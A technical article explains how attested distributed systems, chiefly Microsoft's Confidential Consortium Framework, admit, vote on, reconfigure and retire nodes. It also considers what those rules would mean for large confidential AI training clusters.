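# How attested distributed systems admit, remove and replace nodes, and what carries over to AI training clusters

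## Attested nodes, replicated services and synchronous training jobs

In an attested distributed system, each machine must show what code it runs, in a statement signed by its own hardware, before the others share keys or data with it. The technique is part of confidential computing, which *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (Confidential Computing Consortium, 2023) defines as protecting data in use by computing on it inside a hardware-based, attested trusted execution environment. Disk and network encryption, now common, does not protect data in use, because a program needs its data unencrypted and whoever runs the machine can read it then.

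Several deployed systems already work this way. Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework lets parties who distrust one another run services jointly, the messaging service Signal runs groups of replicated enclaves, and key brokers release decryption keys only to machines whose code they have checked. All of them need rules for admitting, replacing and expelling machines. An AI training cluster might use similar rules if a model's owner, or the parties to an agreement, wanted assurance about which servers take part in a run and what they execute. But losing a machine affects a training job very differently from a ledger.

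### What a trusted execution environment protects

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose memory the host's owner and operating system are not supposed to read or change. The program inside works on unencrypted data, and the processor encrypts the results when they go back to main memory, according to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. Some TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, cover part of a single process. Newer ones, such as AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, cover an entire virtual machine. Here, "enclave" means any instance of either kind, although elsewhere the word can mean a physically separate component with its own processor and memory.

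ANSSI notes that the code in a TEE is not secret at launch, because the processor needs it unencrypted to start. A key shipped in the image would therefore be exposed. In every protocol in this field, the enclave has to start without secrets and receive them from outside once someone has checked what it is.

### One server proves itself to another

Suppose server A has just booted and is to join a group that already includes server B. As A booted, its hardware hashed the code and configuration loaded into the TEE. This hash, called the measurement, changes if even one byte of the image changes. B sends A a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once. Software inside A's enclave generates a fresh key pair and requests a report from the hardware. On Intel TDX, according to *PAL*M* (2026), the report covers the virtual machine's image, the TDX module (the Intel software that manages such machines)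 and a field that the virtual machine fills with its own data. A's software can put a hash of the nonce and its new public key in that field. The hardware-signed report is A's attestation.

The nonce stops the operator from replaying an old report from A. The public key ties the report to a channel, because only the enclave that produced the report can decrypt a secret that B encrypts to that key.

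B still has to check the report it received. The signature must lead back to the hardware vendor. On AMD machines, as Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* describes, the chip derives its signing key from a secret unique to that chip and from its firmware versions, and a chain of certificates connects the key to AMD's root. The measurement must match a reference value, the hash that B expects for approved code. B must also check the TCB version, which is the patch level of the trusted computing base, everything on which the TEE's security depends. AMD counts four components in it: the security processor's boot loader, that processor's operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the microcode. Because the signing key depends on these versions, a report signed at one patch level fails the check against the certificate for another. Checking the TCB version lets B detect a machine that runs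 the approved code on firmware with a known vulnerability.

Most later work uses the names that the IETF, the Internet's standards body, gave the parties in this exchange in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues). A is the attester, which produces evidence. The verifier appraises the evidence against reference values and vendor certificates, and the relying party acts on the outcome, for example by releasing a key. One machine may hold several roles, and in the exchange above B is both verifier and relying party. If B also has to prove itself to A, each node is both attester and verifier, which *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (Imamura, 2026) calls mutual attestation.

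The verifier can also be a separate service, which A's evidence can reach in two ways. B can forward the evidence to the verifier and wait for the answer, which Birkholz and colleagues compare to an employer's background check. Or A can send its evidence to the verifier first and get back a signed result, like a passport, to show to B and then to others. The passport route saves work in a large group because one appraisal serves many peers, but the result can become outdated before A shows it to a peer.

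The age of evidence matters because attestation describes a node at one moment. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the attester's state may change immediately after it generates evidence, and that the values in a freshly signed report may date from boot. A nonce therefore proves only that the report was signed recently. If an attacker exploits a bug in A's program an hour after launch, the launch measurement stays the same.

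Passing the check also doesn't give a node permission to join. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of an enterprise that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. A group of enclaves has the same problem, because anyone can buy the right processor and start a copy of a published image on it.

A training server is harder to attest than a CPU-only machine because it also contains GPUs. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential-computing mode that extends the protected area to GPU memory and encrypts the links, and a GPU in this mode can produce its own evidence. *Remote ATtestation procedureS* treats such a machine as a composite device, in which one lead attester collects the evidence from the parts and passes it on. *C8s* (2026), a confidential version of the cluster manager Kubernetes, takes this approach for GPU servers.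 It includes the GPU's evidence in the server's combined report, and one service verifies that evidence together with the CPU measurement.

### A replicated service

The first kind of group that nodes join this way is a replicated service, in which several nodes hold copies of the same state, such as a ledger of transactions, so that the service survives when a machine fails. To keep the copies consistent, one node, the leader, orders all changes and sends them to the others. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works in Microsoft's system, where the leader is called the "primary". The leader executes a request, appends the result to its ledger and copies it to the other nodes. It also signs the ledger at regular intervals. Once enough nodes hold such a signature, everything before it in the ledger counts as committed.

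"Enough" means a majority, called the quorum. With *n* nodes, the framework tolerates *f* = ⌊(*n* − 1)/2⌋ crashed ones. A five-node service therefore continues with two nodes down, because the leader and the two others form a majority of three. With three down, the remaining two cannot commit anything. Adding a sixth node would still allow only two failures, because a majority of six is four.

A majority is required because any two majorities share at least one node. With five nodes, for example, any two groups of three have at least one member in common (3 + 3 − 5 = 1). When the leader fails, a candidate needs votes from a majority to replace it, and a node votes only for a candidate whose ledger is at least as up to date as its own. Any majority includes at least one node that holds the latest committed change, so a candidate without that change cannot win.

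This arithmetic accounts for nodes that stop, but not for nodes that send false messages. To rule those out, Howard and colleagues rely on attestation, assuming that once a node's attestation has passed, its TEE can be trusted to run the protocol as written. If that assumption fails for even one member, counting crashes is no longer enough.

A five-node service that has lost one node can survive only one more loss until the group removes the dead node and admits a healthy one. This change in which nodes count towards the quorum is called reconfiguration. The framework records it as a ledger entry, which the nodes commit by majority like any other.

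### A synchronous training job

Training a large language model means repeating one step many times. In each step, the GPUs run the model on a batch of text, calculate how each weight should change, and apply the changes. No single GPU can hold or train a large model, so engineers divide the work among many. *Collective Communication for Distributed LLM Systems* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual methods. In data parallelism, each group of GPUs has a full copy of the model and its own part of the data. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic within a layer across GPUs, and pipeline parallelism assigns different layers to different GPUs. Large jobs combine these methods.

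However the work is split, the participants combine their results through collective operations. The most familiar is all-reduce, which adds up a value from every participant and returns the total to all of them. It completes only when every participant has contributed. On one cluster of NVIDIA H100 GPUs that Song and colleagues cite, collective operations took 22 to 47% of the time per training step for GPT-3 and Llama-2 under tensor parallelism.

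A single broken GPU, network card or cable therefore stalls the entire training task (*SHIFT*, 2025). To recover from such failures, training jobs save checkpoints, which are states from which they can resume. A checkpoint contains the model, the state of the optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights) and whatever else the job needs to resume, all from the same point in training (*SCOUT*, 2026). After a failure, the engineers or their software replace the faulty part, restart the job and load the last good checkpoint. The job loses any work done since that checkpoint.

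Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe the practice at Meta, where an ordinary step takes about 20 seconds. They write that most large systems need all GPUs to be healthy at the same time, and that collective communication libraries typically require the full list of members at start-up and do not support changing it later. They propose training several replicas of the model side by side, so that one can drop out while the others continue. A single failure still takes a whole replica of thousands of GPUs offline.

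The running example from here on is a job on 2,048 servers with eight GPUs each, or 16,384 GPUs in all. Salpekar and colleagues report a similar scale for Llama 3, the 405-billion-parameter model that Meta trained on 16,000 GPUs. If one server stops, the other 2,047 wait, whereas the five-node ledger can keep running with two machines stopped. If the job saved a checkpoint every ten minutes (an interval chosen for illustration), a failure just before a save would waste about 2,700 GPU-hours.

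The example is hypothetical in assuming that all these servers run inside TEEs. Published measurements come from much smaller systems. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested one eight-GPU server at the company Confidential.ai, with the protection switched on and off on the same hardware. Training took 11 to 13% longer in two configurations and 24% longer in a third that used a lower-precision number format. They attribute the whole slowdown to encrypting the traffic between GPUs; the computation itself ran at full speed.

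They did not measure transfers between servers, which look harder. With the protection on, the network card cannot read and write GPU memory directly, so data must go from GPU to CPU, across the network, and from CPU to GPU again. This encrypted path carries about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU. TDISP, a newer standard for attaching devices to enclaves, should remove the detour once GPUs and network cards both support it. Until someone publishes figures for a job that spans many servers, the 11 to 13% is better read as a lower bound for the example than as an estimate.

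The full job would also require verifying 18,432 reports, one for each server's virtual machine and one for each GPU.

### The operator as adversary

Every protocol in the following sections has to withstand an operator who controls the hosts, the network and the disks, but not the inside of a TEE. Howard and colleagues make this assumption for the framework. They distrust the operating system, the hypervisor, the BIOS and all other software on the host, and they assume a malicious host may modify or roll back storage. Such an operator can stop any machine, delay or replay messages, give a restarting node an old copy of its disk, or launch extra copies of an approved image.

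The assumption does not cover bugs in the enclave's code, and attestation cannot rule them out because it only identifies the program. The framework also offers no special protection against an operator who deliberately attacks availability. This second gap is large for a training job, because an operator can stall the run by pulling one cable, and no membership protocol can prevent that.

The assumption about the inside of the TEE sometimes fails as well. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) observes that TEEs have trended towards very low overhead, even when this makes them less resistant to physical attack. This is a problem when the adversary has physical access to the machines, because an attacker who extracts an attestation key can forge evidence.

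### What a membership protocol has to settle

Ledgers, enclave groups, key brokers and training jobs answer the same questions in different ways.

- Who decides on admission? It may be a vote among people, a policy file on a key broker, or a rule compiled into the members' own code. The operator usually supplies the machine, so the decision has to rest somewhere the operator cannot overrule it.
- On what evidence? The measurement and the TCB version are the minimum. A group may also want to know which particular machine is applying, for the reason that the laptop example illustrates.
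- What secret does the newcomer receive? In the framework, a node whose attestation has passed gets the key that encrypts the ledger and the private key that identifies the service to its users. A training server would need at least the key to the checkpoints.
- How does a node leave? It may retire in good order, crash, or face expulsion because its code or hardware is no longer acceptable. In a replicated service the departure also changes the quorum.
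- What can it still decrypt afterwards? Taking a node off the list erases nothing from its memory. If its TEE is sound, the group secret stays locked inside, and correct code can delete it. If the group expelled the node because the TEE was flawed, the operator may already have a copy. Rekeying, which means replacing the group secret, then protects later data, but anything that the operator stored under the old key remains readable.

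## How the Confidential Consortium Framework admits nodes and approves code

In a service built on Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework, a new node must pass two checks before it receives any secrets. Existing nodes first compare its attestation with a list of approved code versions. The consortium members, who vote on the service's rules and membership, then decide whether to admit that node. Code inside the enclaves enforces both checks, so an operator who controls every host cannot skip them unless the members have agreed to allow it.

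### Operators, members and users

The framework separates operators, who run the machines, from consortium members, who vote on the rules, the code and the list of nodes, and from users, who send requests to the application. Howard and colleagues give the example of a banking application governed by a group of financial institutions. Its users can credit and debit accounts, but only a financial regulator may call the function that lists customers whose total funds exceed a threshold. The institutions would not need to own any of the nodes, which could all be in one cloud provider's data centre.

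Because of this separation, the framework does not use a protocol that tolerates malicious nodes. Such protocols are safe only while a certain share of the participants, often two-thirds, behave correctly. Howard and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic in a cloud, where the parties do not all run their own nodes. If one provider runs every node, a dishonest provider makes all of them suspect. The framework therefore relies on attestation to protect against the operator, and on votes to stop any one member from changing the rules alone.

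Members need only cryptographic keys, not a node or a TEE. They don't have to be online at the same time, because the service stores proposals and votes on its ledger until enough votes have arrived. The threat model treats individual members as untrusted, like operators and users, but this holds only if the consortium consists of several independent parties and has a suitable constitution. The constitution is the program that defines the possible governance actions and the votes that each needs.

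### From start-up to full membership

An operator creates the service by starting its first node with a configuration file, which contains the constitution and the certificates of the initial members. The first node generates the service identity, a key pair that lets users recognise the service. Until the members vote to open the service to users, it is in an "opening" state and admits any node with a valid attestation and approved code, without a vote on the node. The operator has chosen almost everything up to that point, including the constitution, so members should check those choices before they vote.

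Microsoft's *Running a CCF Service* describes how an operator adds a machine to a service that is already open.

1. The operator starts the new node with the address of an existing node and the service's certificate. The new node generates its own key pair. The private key stays in enclave memory, and the SHA-256 hash of the public key becomes the node's identifier.
2. The new node opens an encrypted connection from its enclave to the existing node's enclave and sends a join request with its attestation.
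3. The existing node verifies the attestation and checks that the new node runs a code version that members have approved. If either check fails, the new node cannot join.
4. If both succeed, the service records the node as Pending. A Pending node has none of the group's secrets and no part in the quorum. It asks the service at regular intervals whether its status has changed.
5. A member proposes to admit the node, using its identifier, and the members vote. If they accept, the node's status becomes Trusted, and the service begins the change to its quorum that the next section explains.
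6. The next time the node asks, the reply contains the service's private key and the ledger secrets, which encrypt the private entries on the ledger. The node copies the ledger, either from the beginning or from a snapshot. Once it reaches the entry that records its own admission, it uses the service's private key to endorse its certificate, and users can connect to it as they would to any other node.

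The operator, whom the protocol does not trust, supplies the certificate in the first step. A dishonest operator could supply a different certificate, but the new node would then join another service and receive that service's secrets.

Members vote on an identifier derived from a key that exists in one enclave's memory, so they approve a single running instance and not a machine. If the instance crashes, the key is lost. Howard and colleagues describe nodes as ephemeral for this reason. A crashed node rejoins with a new identity instead of resuming from its disk, which might be out of date. Under the default rules, every restart therefore needs another vote, which is a small burden for a ledger with five nodes. In the running example, members could admit all 2,048 servers in one vote, because a proposal can contain many actions, but they would have to vote again whenever a server restarted.

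Members also can't learn from the identifier whose machine they are admitting. An operator can attach a label to a node, such as its name in a cluster manager, and the service publishes the label with the node's other details. But a dishonest operator can attach a false label. Members who care about the particular machine, like the enterprise that wants only its own laptops on its network, need other evidence.

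### The constitution

The constitution is a set of JavaScript scripts that define three functions, and Microsoft's documentation includes several sample versions. `validate` checks that a proposal is well formed, for example that it contains only known actions with the right parameters, without consulting the service's data. `resolve` takes the proposal and the votes so far and returns "accepted", "rejected" or "open". It can read the service's data, such as the current list of members, but cannot change anything. Only `apply`, which carries out accepted proposals, can write to the service's state.

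A proposal is a short document that lists one or more actions. In the default constitution, members can use these actions to add users or members, approve a node or a code version, replace the application's JavaScript, or replace the constitution itself. A ballot is a small program that can simply return "true" or can depend on the proposal and the current state of the service. For instance, a member could write a ballot that approves a new node only while the service has fewer than five nodes.

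According to Microsoft's *Proposing and Voting for a Proposal*, members sign their proposals and votes, and the service records every governance operation in plaintext on the ledger. Anyone with a copy of the ledger can therefore check who voted for each node and each code version without decrypting the private entries.

The default `resolve` accepts a proposal once a strict majority of members has voted for it. With four equal members that means three votes, as in the example in Microsoft's *Governance*. Submitting a proposal does not count as voting for it. In a sample session in Microsoft's *Common Governance Operations*, the service reports zero ballots after one member submits a proposal, and reports it as accepted only after two other members have voted.

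In one of the sample constitutions, any member can veto a proposal by voting against it before a majority has voted in favour, and the proposal is then rejected immediately. Once a majority has voted in favour, the script returns "accepted" and the service carries out the proposal at once. In a five-member consortium, three quick votes in favour would therefore leave the other two members no chance to use their veto. To guarantee every member that chance, a consortium would have to change the script, for example so that it waits for a ballot from every member.

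A dependable veto would also put availability at risk. Crashed nodes need a vote to return, so a member could veto every replacement until further crashes left the service without a quorum. Similarly, Howard and colleagues note that if enough members lose their keys, governance and disaster recovery (restarting the service from a surviving copy of the ledger) both become impossible.

Another sample lets members with an operator role add and remove nodes without a majority vote. A more elaborate version adds "operator provisioners", who can only appoint and remove operators. Neither role counts towards the majority for other decisions. The script also bars any member who holds a share of the disaster recovery key from being an operator, which separates the power to add machines from the power to decrypt an old ledger.

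These rules let the operator choose the machines but leave the choice of code to the other members, since changing the list of approved versions still needs a majority vote. This suits a service whose machines fail much more often than its code changes. But it removes the vote on each node, which is the only point at which a person can refuse a machine whose attestation passes. An operator that had found a way to read a TEE's memory could add its own machine without asking anyone and extract the ledger secret from it.

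Under the default constitution, the same strict majority that admits a node can also change all of these rules. It can replace the constitution or install application code that returns private records to anyone who asks. Howard and colleagues advise members to examine each proposal carefully to avoid approving one that leaks confidential data. The framework protects members against the operator and a minority of other members, but a majority acting together can remove that protection.

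### One replacement on the ledger

Howard and colleagues tested replacing a node on a service with three nodes, n0, n1 and n2, and three consortium members, m0, m1 and m2, under the default constitution. They killed the leader, n0. Writes stopped until n2 won an election, while n1 continued to answer reads.

The test software, acting as the operator, then copied a snapshot of the service's state to a new host and started node n3 there. The ledger entries below show what followed. Each entry's number gives the view, which is a period under one leader, and then the entry's position in the ledger.

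| Entry | Proposal p3 | Ballots in favour | Status of n0 | Status of n3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.198408 | Not yet submitted | None | Trusted | Pending |
| 3.207341 | Open | None | Trusted | Pending |
| 3.208098 | Open | m0 | Trusted | Pending |
| 3.209096 | Accepted | m0, m1 | Retiring | Trusted |
| 3.210844 | Accepted | m0, m1 | Retired | Trusted |

The proposal, p3, would admit n3 and remove n0, and members could not approve one action without the other. m0 submitted the proposal and then voted for it separately. m1's vote in favour meant that two of the three members had agreed, and the entry that recorded it also changed the status of both nodes. m2 did not vote. n0 had been dead since before the first of these entries, but it counted as a Trusted node until the members removed it. It then passed through an intermediate state, Retiring, which keeps the quorum safe.

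Between the proposal and its acceptance, the ledger grew by about 1,750 entries, so users' writes continued during the vote. The experiment did not measure how long a real vote would take, because the test software cast the ballots. One more crash during the vote would have stopped all writes. In the training job, 2,047 servers would become idle immediately and stay idle until enough members had voted.

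### Approving a new version of the code

The list of approved code also governs software updates. Fixing a bug in the enclave's code changes its measurement, and existing nodes refuse any machine that runs the fixed version until members approve it. In the default constitution, this approval also invalidates all other open proposals, probably because members voted on them when a different set of versions could join.

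Microsoft's *Code Upgrade* gives an example with three nodes. After the members approve the new version, the operators add three nodes that run it, and the members vote them in, bringing the total to six. The old nodes then retire one at a time. When the leader retires, writes stop for a few seconds while the others elect a successor, but reads continue. Finally, the members remove the old version from the list of approved versions. Otherwise, an operator could later start a node with the old bug, and its attestation would still pass.

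Operators with fewer spare machines can replace nodes in place, stopping one old node and starting one new node until all are replaced. Microsoft calls this the safest way to restart or replace nodes because it avoids a deadlock. The service can accept a new node only while a majority of its current nodes is running. If an operator stopped two of three old nodes first, the remaining one could not admit replacements, and only disaster recovery could bring the service back. Adding all the new nodes first temporarily doubles the hardware needed, but a three-node service can then survive at least one crash at every stage. If a three-node service replaces nodes in place, a crash during a swap would leave it without a majority.

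During an update, nodes running the old and new code share a ledger, and each must be able to read what the other writes. This failed in versions 6.0.0 and 6.0.1 of the framework. According to Microsoft's *5.x to 6.0 Migration Guide*, nodes on those versions could crash if one of them had been leader and a node on version 5 then took over and signed the ledger. Microsoft fixed the bug in 6.0.2 and recommends that services upgrade directly to that version. Attestation could not have prevented the crashes, because every node was running code the members had approved.

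Members can change a JavaScript application by vote, without replacing any nodes, because the service keeps the application's code in its own state and not in the measured image. The measurement therefore does not identify the application. A user who wants to know how the service will treat a request has to check both the nodes' attestation and the application code in the ledger's public governance records.

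### What a node must match on AMD and Intel hardware

When Howard and colleagues described the framework in 2023, it ran mainly on Intel SGX, and its support for AMD SEV-SNP was experimental. AMD has since become the main platform. Microsoft describes version 5.0.0 in its release notes as the last long-term support release for SGX. It later began deleting the options for building SGX versions from the source code, in a change titled *Initial removal of SGX targets*. The documentation for the 5.x releases still covers both platforms.

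A running service can move from Intel to AMD through an ordinary code update. Members approve the AMD version, operators add AMD nodes, and the Intel nodes retire. Until the Intel nodes retire, both kinds of enclave hold the same secrets, and a flaw in either could expose them.

The change of platform affects speed and the amount of code that members have to trust. In the 2023 tests, a five-node service running a simple C++ application handled about 64,800 writes per second inside SGX and 118,000 without it. Howard and colleagues cited early benchmarks in which SEV-SNP's overhead was only 2 to 8%. But they had chosen SGX partly because an SGX enclave contains much less code than a protected virtual machine. On AMD, members also have to trust the virtual machine's operating system.

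Members also have more to approve on AMD than on SGX, where the list of approved code held one identifier per version. According to Microsoft's *AMD SEV-SNP*, a node that runs in one of Azure's confidential containers must match approved values for two parts of its attestation report, the measurement and the host data. The measurement covers the "utility VM", the small virtual machine that Azure uses to launch the container. The host data contains the hash of a security policy that describes the container's allowed states and state changes. A new container image needs a new policy, so a routine code update changes the host data.

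Members can approve the utility VM by listing its exact measurement, or by listing an issuer and requiring each new node to present a document that contains the measurement and is signed by that issuer. If they list an issuer, they don't have to vote on new versions of the utility VM, but the issuer gains control over part of the code that the members are supposed to approve.

Since version 6.0 the service has also checked the TCB version. Members can set a minimum for each processor model, with a separate value for each of the four components of AMD's TCB version. The minimum applies when a node joins, so raising it keeps out new nodes with old firmware, but nodes that are already Trusted stay until the members vote to remove them.

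The first node of a new service fills in these values from its own environment. Microsoft points out that the list is then correct if later nodes have the same hardware and software. But if the operator starts the service on outdated firmware, that firmware version becomes the minimum. Members would have to check the value before they open the service, or raise it afterwards by a vote. Services that upgrade from version 5 have to set the minimum by hand, and new nodes may fail to join until they do.

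Outside Azure, a node usually fetches the certificates for its AMD chip from AMD's server when it starts. Microsoft warns that this can take tens of seconds if the network is slow or the server rate-limits requests. That delay is acceptable for a five-node ledger, but 2,048 training servers starting together would probably need a local copy of the certificates.

### Who votes in Microsoft's own products

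Microsoft has offered the framework in two managed products, but only Azure Managed CCF gave customers the votes. It became available as a preview in November 2023, according to Microsoft's *Public Preview* (2023). Microsoft ran the service on three or more attested machines, and the customers' representatives were the consortium members. Microsoft's *Overview of Azure Managed Confidential Consortium Framework* explains that customers could customise the constitution when they created the service and change it later. This matches the framework's design, which separates running the machines from voting.

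In a notice to customers, Microsoft says this product "is being deprecated and will no longer receive updates or support" and recommends moving to Azure Confidential Ledger.

Azure Confidential Ledger is an append-only store for records whose integrity matters, such as audit trails. ShubhraS (2022) announced its general release on a Microsoft blog in July 2022, in *Azure confidential ledger is now Generally Available!*, and Microsoft still offers it. Russinovich (2026), Azure's chief technology officer, uses it in his design for the Edge browser's passkey service to store data for recovering users' accounts.

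Customers of Azure Confidential Ledger control who can read and write their ledger, but they do not appear to have any vote on its nodes or code. In the 2024 version of *Architecture*, Microsoft promised an optional consortium for several parties "in the future". By June 2026 Microsoft had removed that sentence, and *Architecture* described a platform that the product shares with Microsoft's Signing Transparency Ledger, a record of software signing that Microsoft manages itself. In September 2026 Microsoft still stated on the product page that customers would "soon" be able to add multiple parties. Microsoft does not name the current consortium members in its overview of the product. If customers cannot be members, the votes presumably belong to Microsoft, which also runs the machines.

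The product's recovery process supports the same conclusion. In the framework, a service that has lost its quorum can decrypt its private records only after enough members have submitted their shares of a recovery key. Microsoft writes that its monitoring starts recovery automatically when a ledger's health falls below a threshold, which would be difficult if customers held the shares.

In the same overview, Microsoft claims that no one, "not even Microsoft", is above the ledger. The claim holds against an administrator with access to the hosts, who sees only encrypted memory and cannot edit the ledger's files without invalidating the signatures, regardless of who holds the votes. But it does not hold against Microsoft itself if Microsoft is the only consortium member. As the only voter, Microsoft could approve a version of the code that copies out private records and then admit nodes that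 run it.

The customer might still be able to detect this. The approval would leave a signed, plaintext entry on the ledger, but that would help only customers who obtained the ledger and read its governance records. Microsoft encouraged Managed CCF customers to do so and supplied scripts for checking the ledger's integrity. Customers of Azure Confidential Ledger can also save receipts, which are signed proofs that a record was in the ledger at a certain position. A third party can verify a receipt offline. If the company later rewrote the history, the new version would contradict the saved receipts. Receipts do not protect confidentiality, because a customer who detects a leak cannot reverse it.

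Microsoft also encourages applications to authenticate the ledger's nodes before exchanging data with them. This check is most useful if the customer has an independent source for the expected measurements and repeats the check after each update. It could also show whether the ledger still runs on Intel SGX, which is unclear from the documentation. The overview of Azure Confidential Ledger still says that client connections end inside SGX enclaves, although the framework's developers have been removing support for SGX.

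Organisations that want several independent members can still host the open-source framework themselves. They would then have to find operators, patch the machines and decide, before the service opens, which outside parties get the first member certificates.

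## How the framework changes its set of voting nodes and retires old ones

When members accept a proposal to admit or remove nodes, the service records the result in its ledger as a reconfiguration transaction that changes the status of one or more nodes. The nodes that are Trusted after this transaction form the new configuration, the set whose majority makes a quorum. According to Howard and colleagues, a single transaction can add and remove any number of nodes, so a service can move from any set of machines to any other without stopping. But the nodes receive the transaction at different times, and until it has reached them all, their lists of voting nodes differ.

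### Majorities in the old and new sets

Suppose a service with nodes A, B and C moves to C, D and E, and each node switches to the new set as soon as it receives the entry for the change. If A and B have not received the entry yet, they still form a majority of the old set, while D and E form a majority of the new one. The two pairs have no node in common, so each could elect a leader and commit entries, and the service would have two histories.

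To prevent this, every node keeps a list of active configurations. The list starts with the current configuration, and a node adds a new one as soon as it writes the reconfiguration entry to its own ledger, without waiting for the entry to commit. While the list holds more than one configuration, a leader needs a majority in each to commit anything, and a candidate needs a majority in each to win an election. In the example, that means two of A, B and C, and two of C, D and E. A, C and D would be enough, because C counts in both sets.

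If A and B have not received the entry, they can still elect a leader by themselves. This is safe because a candidate that has the entry also needs votes from at least two of A, B and C. At least one of those votes must come from A or B, and a node votes only once in each view.

The reconfiguration entry commits with the next signature on the ledger, like any other entry. Each node that learns of the commit drops the earlier configurations from its list. If the leader fails before the entry commits, the next leader may not have it, in which case the nodes that do have it delete it and the configuration it added. The list never becomes empty, because its first configuration is either the initial one or one that has already committed, and elections cannot undo a committed entry.

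During the change, the service depends on both the old and new sets of voting nodes. Microsoft's *Consensus Protocol* describes the smallest case, a one-node service that adds a second node. A majority of the new set is both nodes, so the first node cannot commit the change until the second acknowledges it. If the second node crashed before acknowledging it, the service would stop, although it had been running normally on one node.

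In general, the old and new sets can each lose only as many nodes as they could on their own. In the move from A, B and C to C, D and E, each set can lose one. B and D could both crash, because A and C would still be a majority of the old set, and C and E of the new one. If A and B crashed, the old set would lose its majority and the service would stop, even though the members had just voted to remove both nodes. Operators therefore have to keep old machines running until the change is complete.

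### Comparison with Raft

The framework's protocol evolved from Raft, a widely used protocol for keeping replicated ledgers consistent. Raft can change membership in two ways. In joint consensus, the leader writes an entry that puts both the old and new sets in force and, once that commits, a second entry that leaves only the new set. In the other method, the leader can add or remove only one node at a time, so any majority of the old set overlaps with any majority of the new one. When four nodes grow to five, for example, a majority of either set has at least three of the same five nodes, so the two majorities share at least one node. But replacing two machines out of three this way takes four changes.

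The framework's method is closer to joint consensus, since it requires a majority of both the old and the new nodes, but it needs only one log entry to change the quorum. Howard and colleagues see this as most useful for replacing crashed nodes, because a faster change shortens the period in which the service can tolerate fewer further crashes.

The one-at-a-time method also had a flaw, which *Notes on Raft's Reconfiguration Bug* (2024) traces to changes that compete with each other. Suppose a service has nodes W, X, Y and Z. One leader starts to add V but loses contact before the change spreads, and the next leader removes W. Majorities of each new set overlap with majorities of the original, but majorities of the two new sets need not overlap with each other. W, Z and V are a majority of the first new set, and X and Y are a majority of the second. To prevent this, a new leader must commit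 an entry of its own before it starts any change. Joint consensus and the framework's method do not have this problem, because each new set still needs a majority of the set it replaces.

### Retiring a node in two steps

Once the reconfiguration entry commits, a removed node no longer counts towards the quorum. The operator still can't switch it off, because the leader learns of the commit before the other nodes do.

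Microsoft illustrates this with a one-node service that replaces Node 0 with Node 1. The entry commits once both nodes have it, and Node 0, as leader, is the first to detect the commit. If Node 0 shut down then, Node 1 would still have both configurations on its list. To win an election or commit anything, it would need a majority of the old set, which is Node 0 alone, so the service would be stuck even though it had lost no data.

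The framework therefore uses a second entry. The first entry changes the node's status to Retiring. Once it commits, the leader writes the second, which changes the status to Retired and needs a majority only in the new set. After the second entry commits, the operator can safely switch the node off. Any later leader must hold this entry, because a candidate needs all committed entries to win an election. A leader writes the second entry only after the first has committed, so every later leader can tell that the old set no longer matters. If the leader changes between the two entries, the new leader must commit the first before it writes the second.

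The names have since changed. In Microsoft's current documentation, the first entry sets the status to Retired and the second sets a separate flag, `retired_committed`. A node listed as Retired in a current ledger may therefore still be needed, whereas in the ledger that Howard and colleagues printed in 2023, the operator could switch off a node with that status. The service publishes a list of removable nodes, so operators don't have to work this out from the ledger.

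Until the second step is complete, a removed node continues to vote in elections. A removed leader also continues to copy its ledger to the others, but it stops executing new requests once its retirement has committed. It then sends a message to the most up-to-date node in the new set, which stands for election immediately instead of waiting to detect that the leader has gone. A leader sends the same message if its host signals it to terminate, which shortens the interruption when a machine must shut down before the members can vote.

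An operator who switches off a retiring node too early can stop the service but cannot split it into two histories, because the remaining nodes still need majorities in both the old and new sets of voting nodes.

### Six bugs in the protocol

The framework's protocol differs enough from Raft that existing proofs about Raft do not cover it. Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, checked the protocol separately and found six bugs. Azure Confidential Ledger was already running on the framework, but the developers fixed all six before any affected a user.

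The team wrote a specification in TLA+, a formal language that describes a system as a set of variables and the steps that can change them. Their specification has 13 variables and 17 kinds of step, such as a node standing for election or a leader signing the ledger. It allows messages to arrive late, out of order or not at all. The most important property to check was that no two nodes ever commit different entries at the same position in the ledger.

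The team then used three methods. The first was model checking, in which a program works through every state that the specification allows and reports any sequence of steps that breaks a property. The number of states is unlimited, so the team had to cap the number of views, requests and membership changes. A clean result therefore covers only cases within those caps. The second was simulation, in which the program follows random sequences of steps for a fixed time. Simulation is less thorough, but it found bugs quickly.

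The third method, trace validation, compares the C++ code with the specification. The team added 15 logging statements to the code it runs in tests, and a program checked whether the specification allowed each recorded run. A mismatch meant the code, the specification or the logging was wrong. Setting this up took about two engineer-months, spread over four months. The checks now run automatically as developers change the framework.

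| Bug | What the code did | How the team found it |
|---|---|---|
| Election tally | Counted votes against the old and new sets combined | Model checking |
| Earlier leader's entries | Let a new leader commit old entries without adding one of its own | Comparing the code with Raft's rules; simulation later showed that the first fix was unsafe |
| Rejection treated as progress | Could let a leader commit entries too early after a follower rejected a message | Trace validation, then simulation |
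| Early truncation | Could let a follower delete committed entries after an outdated rejection reached the leader | Trace validation |
| Overstated acknowledgement | Let a follower acknowledge entries that might conflict with the leader's | Trace validation |
| Early retirement | Let a retiring node stop responding too soon | Simulation |

The first five could have made the ledger inconsistent, and the last could have stopped the service. Two of the six, the election tally and the early retirement, concern membership.

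The election bug broke the rule about separate majorities. The original code counted a simple majority, which was correct while the set of nodes was fixed, but the developers did not update it properly when they added reconfiguration. When two configurations were active, the code merged them and required a majority of the combined set.

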